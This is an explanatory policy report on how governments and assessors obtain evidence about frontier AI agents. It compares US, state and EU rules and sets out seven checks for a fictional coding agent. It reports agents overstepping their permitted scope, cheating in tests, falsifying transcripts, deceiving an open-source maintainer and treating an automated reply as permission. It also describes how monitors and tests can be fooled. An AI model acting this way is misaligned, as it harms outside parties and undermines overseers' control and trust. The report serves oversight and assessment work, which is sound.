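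OpenAI wants shared limits because its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether other developers were applying similar standards. A common rule would reduce that disadvantage for cautious companies. The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

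## What can governments already ask a developer to show them?

As of December 2026, the European Union can demand information about the most powerful models and fine developers that withhold it. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The US federal government and the United Kingdom still rely mainly on developers agreeing to share information. Most of these arrangements cover a model or a company's general procedures, and none routinely gives a government a list of what a particular agent can access and do.

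### The main arrangements compared

The table covers the rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

| Arrangement | Who it covers | What the government gets, and when | Does internal use count? | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer a model with strong hacking ability | Access to the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Only if the developer offers the model | Federal agencies, with classified tests | None |
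| NIST's testing agreements | Companies that sign, including Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after public release | Access depends on a public release | NIST's testing centre | None in law |
| White House accord | Six US companies | No documents; reports go to a committee of the company's board | Yes, during training and deployment | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | None |
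| US incident practices | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Voluntary reports of incidents and near misses | Yes | Outside auditors, if the company follows the advice | None |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of very large models; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | A public framework, a report with each new model, regular summaries of internal risks, incident reports | Yes | The attorney general can sue; no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
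| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | Largely as in California, with faster incident reports | Largely as in California | An office within the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers that sell models with "systemic risk" in the EU | Technical documents on request, a report on each model, incident reports | Partly | The European Commission, which can also test the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
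| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that agree | Access to models before release | If the developer agrees | The institute | None |

### Federal access before a release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining models before release. The NSA measures a model's hacking ability with classified tests, and its director decides whether the model meets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access is meant to let partners such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

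The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or approval. Whether a model is covered depends only on its hacking ability, so the order, like the companies' own capability thresholds, leaves out what an agent has access to.

The scheme counts its 30 days back from a release, so it is poorly suited to internal use. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, for example, was only for OpenAI's internal use and had no release. A developer may ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the order sets no date for doing so.

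Outsiders can't tell how thorough the reviews are. The administration finalised the framework by the beginning of August and has kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose who took part. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". His statement confirms that a review took place, but not what the reviewers examined or whether they asked for changes.

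The policy consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments should review powerful models before release, but argues that the process needs published thresholds and fixed timelines. She compares it with export controls, which for decades have set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so a company could work out whether the rules applied to it even though the government kept its own assessment methods secret.

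A columnist in Semafor's *View* was less worried about the secrecy, because nobody yet has a reliable way to certify a model as safe. He thought the scheme's main benefit was giving the government an early look at new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private. De Mooy's proposal could meet that concern, because the government could publish the threshold for a review and the documents it expects without revealing its test questions or what it learned about attacks.

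The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three possible gaps in the voluntary approach. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Politico's reporting, cited by Semafor, suggests the second concern is realistic, since the reviews would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software.

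In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden note that the order has no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do so may be at a disadvantage for government contracts or selection as trusted partners. The government has also used a stronger power. De Mooy writes that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days during the eight weeks after the June order. Developers presumably take that into account when deciding whether to volunteer.

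NIST has separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, predating the order, that let it test major new models before and after public release. Its staff can therefore check whether a problem persists once customers have access. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements didn't provide for publishing the results and didn't include every frontier developer.

NIST's testing centre, previously the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its annual budget is $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for the UK AI Security Institute, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026). US developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, so CAISSI has far more domestic models to examine with about a sixth of the money. The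 budgets may not cover the same work, but the gap still raises doubts about how many models CAISSI can test well.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
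- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

The companies that signed the White House AI accord agree to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord's controls apply during training as well as deployment, so they should cover research agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

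But the evidence stays inside the company. The auditor reports to the board committee, and Delo notes that the accord doesn't require companies to notify regulators or set deadlines for reporting. It also doesn't specify a common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after very different amounts of scrutiny.

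The companies agreed on some dates when they met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that by 31 December each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor, and the companies would announce how they planned to introduce controls on unexpected access to systems. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

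Under this timetable, the auditors start up to a month before they have minimum standards to check against, so the early audits may measure each company against its own rules. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the companies will coordinate through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and acknowledged the need for auditing standards. If the Forum also writes those standards, the companies will have chosen both the auditors and the criteria.

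The accord leaves room for stronger rules, since it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, a federal official who wants to see an auditor's report has to ask the company for it.

### The Super Intelligence Force and federal incident reports

The government has used firmer language about incidents. After Anthropic disclosed its visa applications in October, the new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to follow.

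The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification, but that the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

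It is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report. Delo notes that the Force is not a regulator and that no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. CNA's account of the December meeting gives dates for the accord but none for the reporting system.

Companies do have federal advice on what to report. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of NIST slides from a May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from general information sharing. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others. An incident report is a formal notice to a designated government body about an event that meets set criteria.

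The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA supply some of those criteria. They define control incidents and also "control near-misses", which are events that did not become incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that companies should voluntarily send details of both to CAISSI and the NSA, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate. Any existing legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA still applies.

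Reports of this kind could be more useful than reports of completed break-ins. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's package service in June seems to meet the definition of a control incident, although it had harmed nobody outside the company. If OpenAI had reported it as soon as its staff traced the alert to the agents, the government would have known about it two weeks before the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers. However, the practices did not exist at the time, and companies can still ignore them.

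Victims may hear even later than governments. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the security executive Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One of the ten practices is for developers to coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so it gives a company in Hugging Face's position no right to a warning.

### California, New York and Illinois

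California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these requests into duties. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties, and its penalties, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These large developers have to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. With each new model, developers publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the part outsiders played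 in them.

SB 53 also covers internal use more directly than most laws. The developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risk that a model it uses in-house gets around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This gives the state regular information about models that may never go on sale, but the developer writes the summary and the law doesn't require an independent audit of it.

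The state can penalise a company for making false statements, breaking its own framework or failing to report an incident. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and these employees may be the state's best source of information about what a framework leaves out.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a weakness in the law's definition of an incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of event:

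- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

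The third kind didn't apply because the break-in injured nobody, although there was clearly a loss of control. The fourth comes closest, because researchers from METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. But the state would also have had to conclude that the deception showed a higher risk of catastrophe. A law with a strict reporting deadline can therefore still leave out the best-documented failure of agent containment.

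New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main differences are a shorter deadline for incident reports, higher penalties for repeat violations and a dedicated office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A specialist office could learn to recognise a weak framework, while an attorney general who steps in only after a violation may not have the staff to do so.

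Illinois' SB 315 addresses the lack of outside checking by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records can find out whether staff follow the published framework, which a state can't learn from the framework alone.

Two California bills also deal with the people who do such checks. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. These bills could make audits more trustworthy, but neither would itself require a developer to reveal what its agents can access.

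### The European Union

The EU has the strongest powers to demand evidence. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and keep technical documents ready for inspection.

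Many developers meet these duties through the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a company gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, how it tested the model and which safeguards it applies. It is normally due before the model goes on the EU market. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

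These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now formally ask a developer for documents or any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are inadequate, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and either test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers.

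The Commission can impose much larger fines than US states can, which gives a developer a much stronger financial reason to answer it fully. For a developer with $30 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine of 3% would be $900 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, and a large company may care more about its access to the European market than about any fine.

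The Act applies less clearly to a developer's internal use of its models. Its main duties apply once a developer puts a model on the EU market, and its introductory text excludes some models that a company uses only for its own processes. On that reading, the duties would cover only one of OpenAI's two July models, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other was not on sale. However, a developer of a marketed model must also consider risks from that model's development and use. The Commission could argue that this covers the developer's own agents when they run on that model.

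### How soon must a developer report an incident?

The deadlines range from one day to 15 days:

- **California:** 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **New York:** 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred.
- **EU, under the Code of Practice:** two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.
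- **US federal government:** "immediately", according to the Super Intelligence Force, but with no deadline in law.

All the state and EU deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack one day after linking the attack to its own agents, so it would have met a 72-hour, five-day or 15-day deadline.

The false police tip would probably not have counted as an incident under California's law, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe was likely. Anthropic found the tip nine days before it told the police, so a short deadline could have helped, but only if the law had covered the tip. Governments that want to hear about such events need to widen the definition of an incident before they shorten the deadline.

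OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation afterward. A government that receives only the company's own account may learn what happened without being able to check why. The Commission could partly fill this gap by using its powers to request information and test models.

### Access by agreement and by inquiry

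The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, but it now regularly tests models before release by agreement with developers. Levi and colleagues consider this a more institutional role in evaluating models than the one the US order creates. The institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 showed that voluntary testing can produce findings that are uncomfortable for the developer.

When a developer agrees voluntarily to testing, its engineers may share more with a technical partner than its lawyers would send to a regulator, and the two sides can change a test without rewriting a law. But the developer can limit what the institute examines and could withdraw when a test seems likely to go badly, so the institute has a reason to avoid demands that would end the relationship.

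An Australian parliamentary inquiry can also usually call for documents and witnesses, and its public hearings create a public record, unlike a confidential test. It has much less power over a company whose staff and records are overseas. An inquiry also runs for a limited time, so it can't replace regular reports on models and agents that change every few months.

A government needs both the right to see evidence and people who can understand it. China has the opposite problem to Britain's. Delo reports that the Chinese government has extensive power over technology companies, but several agencies share the job of supervising AI and some lack technical ability. Many of the best experts work at research institutes that can't require companies to give them access to their most advanced models or internal logs.

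### Nobody has to list what an agent can reach

To see the common gap, suppose the developer of Mender, the fictional coding agent, is a large company that sells the underlying model in California and Europe.

Under Executive Order 14409, federal testers might measure the model's hacking ability, but they would not ordinarily learn which code repositories Mender can reach. California would get a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, but the summary could omit Mender if the company judged that it posed none. The EU would learn more from the company's model report because, under the Code, developers should consider a model's access to tools and its level of autonomy. But the company could describe these in general terms, such as "coding tools with human review", without naming any system that Mender can change.

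Suppose the developer then lets Mender merge its own changes without an engineer's approval and connects its previously offline package mirror to the internet. The model, its test scores and the company's framework stay the same. A government could keep receiving accurate documents without learning that Mender had become much more dangerous.

In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to define each agent's security boundaries and permitted actions, according to The Vanguard USA. This covers most of the missing information. Developers that follow the advice will already have a list of these boundaries and actions, but the practices don't include sending it to anyone.

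There are good reasons to examine models and frameworks. One model may power thousands of agents, so a dangerous ability found in the model affects all of them. Officials could never read a new permission list for every coding task, and a central collection of such lists would be a valuable target for attackers. Governments could avoid most of this reading by asking for lists only for agents that could cause serious harm, and they could avoid creating a central collection by inspecting the lists at the developer's offices.

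A list from each developer would still not cover everyone who uses agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and agents also need independent incident reporting. It notes that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. It also cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices.

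Company size and training cost are poor guides to these risks. PocketOS didn't train a frontier model, so the state laws would not have required it to report its deleted database. The company that supplied the model might never have learned which permissions the agent had, so in a case like this the deployer would have to provide the list.

Governments can already obtain such a list when they deploy the agent themselves. An agency that buys an agent can require the list in the contract, much as Tsipursky proposed with his authority statements. For a developer's internal agents, the Commission probably has the strongest claim to the list if the agents run on a model sold in the EU, because it can request whatever it needs to assess compliance. It could ask for the contents of an authority statement for each agent, along with any indirect connections.

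## How can an assessor find out whether the plan would hold?

An assessor needs to inspect the systems an agent actually runs on, attack the controls around it, and talk to the people who would have to stop it. Reading the plan and testing the model both help, but neither is likely to reveal a connected package service like the one OpenAI's agents used in July 2026. For an agent that does thousands of tasks a day, no practical number of tests can prove that serious failures are rare enough.

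### Seven checks, in order

The order of the checks matters because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, a team that attacks a copy of the sandbox learns little if the real sandbox has a connection that the copy lacks. The table applies the checks to Mender, the fictional coding agent. Its developer claims less than a 5% chance of serious harm in a first stage with 20 engineers.

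| Check | What the assessor does with Mender | What would count against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the plan with the real configuration | Exports the live permissions and network rules and compares them with the plan | Access to a 41st code repository, a right to merge changes, or staff who can't produce the live settings |
| 2. Trace credentials and network routes | Lists everything Mender can reach, then everything those services can reach | A route to the internet or to production that the plan omits; a working key that nobody owns |
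| 3. Test the controls under attack | Plants hostile packages and hidden code flaws, and triggers actions the monitor should catch | Much worse results than in the developer's own tests, or a developer who insists on choosing the attacks |
| 4. Run realistic tasks | Gives Mender several hundred past jobs, some of them impossible and some with a decoy credential in reach | Mender uses the decoy, weakens a test or reports work it didn't do |
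| 5. Rehearse a shutdown | Orders a stop at a time the staff don't know in advance | A copy still runs, a credential still works, or logs are missing |
| 6. Interview the staff who can stop a release | Talks privately to on-call engineers and the head of security | Engineers who think they need permission to stop Mender, or whom a manager has overruled |
| 7. Check past incidents against past promises | Lists each earlier failure and the promised repair, and asks for proof | A "finished" repair that is missing from the live systems, or an incident that outsiders know about and the developer left out |

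### Checking the configuration and attacking the controls

The assessor should take Mender's settings from the systems that enforce them, such as the firewall and the software that grants access to repositories, because the team's own description may be wrong, as it was in Anthropic's July tests. The assessor should also repeat the comparison later without notice, since someone may widen a permission after an inspection.

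Tracing routes takes more work. According to the plan, Mender can contact only the model and an offline package mirror. The assessor starts inside one of Mender's virtual machines and confirms that it can't reach anything else, then finds out what the mirror can contact and who can write to it. For example, if a build server with internet access and a key to production copies approved packages into the mirror every night, a flaw in the mirror might give Mender a way out through that server. The assessor repeats these checks from each new service until no more turn up, and records who owns every working key found along the way.

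An assessor should attack the controls in combination. In July 2025 the US government's testing centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session. Conventional security testers might have dismissed the flaws, and testing only the model would not have found them.

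Mender's weakest control is the engineers who review its code, so the assessor should test them too. The developer's drill used 20 planted flaws, which left a plausible range of 46–88% for the catch rate. If the assessor planted 100 and the reviewers caught 70, the range would narrow to about 60–78%. The reviewers shouldn't know when the drill is running, and the assessor must remove any missed flaw before it reaches production.

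The realistic tasks should include impossible ones, because many of the July agents broke rules while working on problems they couldn't solve. The assessor also has to examine how Mender reached each result, because a score based only on finished work would hide any cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model takes an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 12.6% of AISI's hacking tests. In The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the figure for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, and all five models in the study cheated at least sometimes. An agent that fixes bugs may cheat much less.

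### Checking the people and the record

A shutdown drill should measure both the delay from the first bad action to the alarm and the delay from the alarm until the last process stops. Developers tend to quote only part of the second delay. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds for its Control Room system, for example, starts when somebody gives the shutdown command. For Mender, the assessor could start 50 copies, have one of them leave a program running in the background, and trigger the monitor on a Sunday night. The developer's plan reports a typical time of six minutes. If that figure comes from weekday afternoon drills that staff were expecting, the assessor should rely on the Sunday result instead.

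Interviews can reveal what a drill can't, such as whether an engineer would stop Mender the day before an important launch. METR has asked developers to let staff speak to evaluators in private. Useful questions are concrete, such as whether the engineer has ever stopped a run, whose approval they would seek first, and what happened to the last person who raised a false alarm. If the head of security says that anyone can stop Mender, but two engineers on the night shift say they would phone a manager, the engineers are describing how the control works in practice.

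For the last check, the assessor should look beyond the developer's list of incidents, because victims, governments and journalists may know of others. In September 2026, for example, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The assessor can then ask when the developer found each incident, whom it told, and which repair it promised. Mender's developer promised to search old records every month for missed cases. An assessor can test that promise by planting a record of a fake incident and checking whether the next search finds it.

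### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's own testing went wrong in the same month as OpenAI's. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two simulated company networks by having seven models attack them, over 122 runs in total. Each agent had to find a target such as a protected piece of data. AISI isolated the agents from its other systems but gave them open internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as OpenAI had in its July tests.

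In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceived the maintainer, who refused the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

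The set-up explains part of this. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI also hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet, although OpenAI notes that the prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But in other runs, an agent went outside the task even though it had everything it needed to solve it properly. According to the passage of the technical report that Willison quoted, it is uncertain how far the model understood that it was acting against real people.

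AISI itself would have done badly on some of the seven checks. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough. It had no live monitoring of the test, so the behaviour began on 25 July but wasn't detected until 28 July, by general network monitoring. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access, is adding live monitoring, and plans to have METR review the incident independently. Anthropic intends to study the Mythos 5 transcripts.

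### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI next tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The agents worked on a security test in a simulated internet with no live systems, again with OpenAI's filters off. AISI counted how often each model completed an attack on software outside the test's scope. Help Net Security reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

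AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. This result is the more worrying one for a deployer, because many controls begin with a written statement of which systems the agent may access.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An assessor should therefore find out what reply Mender receives when it asks for approval and nobody is there, because anything other than a refusal may act as unintended permission.

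How much weight the gap between Astra and Sol deserves depends on the number of runs. The percentages would fit, for example, 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for Sol. The plausible ranges would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so Astra's rate would almost certainly be higher, but the size of the difference would be uncertain.

AISI says the study's main limitation is simulation awareness, meaning that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that its surroundings weren't real. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. It expects OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to block this behaviour, to do so in the public product, though deployers may also need sandboxing and monitoring.

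### What a failure rate can support

The seven models acted outside the test's scope in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 4.5% to 14.4%. But the pooled rate doesn't describe any of the models well. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs combined.

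The runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts and other material in public places, where later agents found and used them. Bad behaviour in one run therefore made bad behaviour in the next more likely, so the real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

A series of test runs without a sandbox escape, or any other failure being tested for, can only put an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. If each independent run has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ *n*. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 100 failures a day at 10,000 runs a day. OpenAI makes the related point in Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

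Mender's safety case assumes that one in 100,000 of its changes contains a serious hidden flaw. Testing alone could support that number only after about 300,000 changes with no such flaw. The 20 engineers in the first stage produce 6,000 changes every three months, so this would take more than 12 years, and somebody would have to examine every change closely enough to find any hidden flaw.

An assessor can learn more by asking how much damage a failure could do. If the first two checks confirm that Mender can't reach outside systems, then even a 1% rate of attempted connections would lead to little more than some blocked tasks. This reasoning doesn't apply to the code that Mender writes, so the assessor should spend more time examining the reviewers than repeating the network tests.

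An assessor can't use AISI's percentages as the failure rate of a commercial agent either. Open internet access, missing filters and unusually hard tasks probably raised them. But a deployed agent may work for days, keep memories between tasks and meet situations that nobody thought to simulate, all of which could raise its own rate. The two studies show that these models can behave this way without being told to, but Mender's developer needs records of Mender at work to estimate how often it would.

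### What weakens a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work, or behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no consequences. Hiding the test is difficult. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and worked out who one of the operators was. But realistic tests are possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that four models did little better than chance at distinguishing AISI's test runs from real coding use. Mender's assessor could run the same check by mixing test transcripts with real ones and asking the model to sort them. The assessor would have to repeat the check for each new model, because the result may change.

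An assessor with only short access to a model will miss behaviour that takes time to appear. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Anthropic reported that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

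Testing only the finished model has a similar weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it wants to be an embedded evaluator and has since signed an agreement with OpenAI. But the July evidence supports it, because one of the two models involved was never meant for release.

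Test results are easy to misread when safeguards have been reduced. A test without filters measures what the model will try, but it takes a test with filters to measure what the product will let through. Nobody can work out from AISI's 29.2%, for example, how often the public version of Astra would complete such an attack. A developer can dismiss a bad result from a test without filters as unrealistic, or use a good result from a test with filters to suggest that the model itself is safe. The assessor therefore needs results from both kinds of test on the same tasks.

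A company that keeps its thresholds secret can choose the pass mark after it has seen the score, and outsiders can't rule out that this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Mender's developer could give the assessor its pass mark in writing before the first test run, and say what would happen if Mender failed.

Developers can also choose tests that suit their models, even unintentionally. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within an authorised target, Sol went beyond it 48% of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, Astra did worse than Sol. Both results may be correct, because the tasks were different. A reader who saw only the launch announcement would have concluded that Astra could be trusted to stay in scope, although OpenAI described the outside findings in the longer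 system card.

Independent testers make mistakes too. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in a little over five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported that a set-up error had started the models further inside the network than AISI intended. The result is still impressive because the models had no login credentials and the older Sol failed every time, but an assessor should apply the first check to the test environment as well as to the agent. AISI also says the models can probably do more than it measured, so a safety case shouldn't treat such a score as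 the upper limit of what an agent can do.

### Documents, tests, audits and embedded evaluators

An assessor needs the developer's help to carry out all seven checks. The number they can do depends on the kind of access they have. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reports and selected evidence; covers few of the checks directly | High if the reviewer takes no payment, but the developer chooses the documents | Low: a few specialists for some weeks |
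| Testing before release | The model, sometimes with safeguards off; covers the fourth check and part of the third | High for a government institute, though the developer can refuse or set conditions | Months to build a good test, then little to repeat it |
| Outside audit | Records, settings and staff, within an agreed scope; can cover all seven on the days of the audit | Weaker when the company hires the auditor | High: a team for weeks or months, usually every year |
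| Embedded evaluators | Continuing access to systems, staff and models in development; can cover all seven repeatedly | At risk from long contact and from dependence on the company's permission | Highest: full-time experts, equipment and security |

Document review is inexpensive, and an assessor can use it to find gaps between a developer's evidence and its conclusions without access to the company's computers. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) examined another Anthropic report and judged that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

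But the reviewer depends on the developer for the facts. Much of the evidence in that report was not public. METR had seen some of it through other work with Anthropic, and did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out. If Mender's developer mistakenly wrote that the package mirror was offline, a document reviewer would probably repeat the mistake.

Audits work well for controls that have a clear standard, such as a rule that every credential expires on time. The first audits under the White House accord may lack such a standard. Evaluators embedded in the company can follow up an odd result the next day and see what happens when a deadline approaches. But they may come to share the company's assumptions, as bank examiners sometimes do after years at the same bank. Rotating evaluators regularly reduces this risk, but some will leave just after learning how the systems work.

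An outside audit plus a week of attacks would probably be enough for Mender's small first stage. Embedded evaluators make more sense for agents that do research inside a frontier developer, where the models and their access change every few weeks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have set up

In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has gone further so far, and on 15 October its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work on those terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

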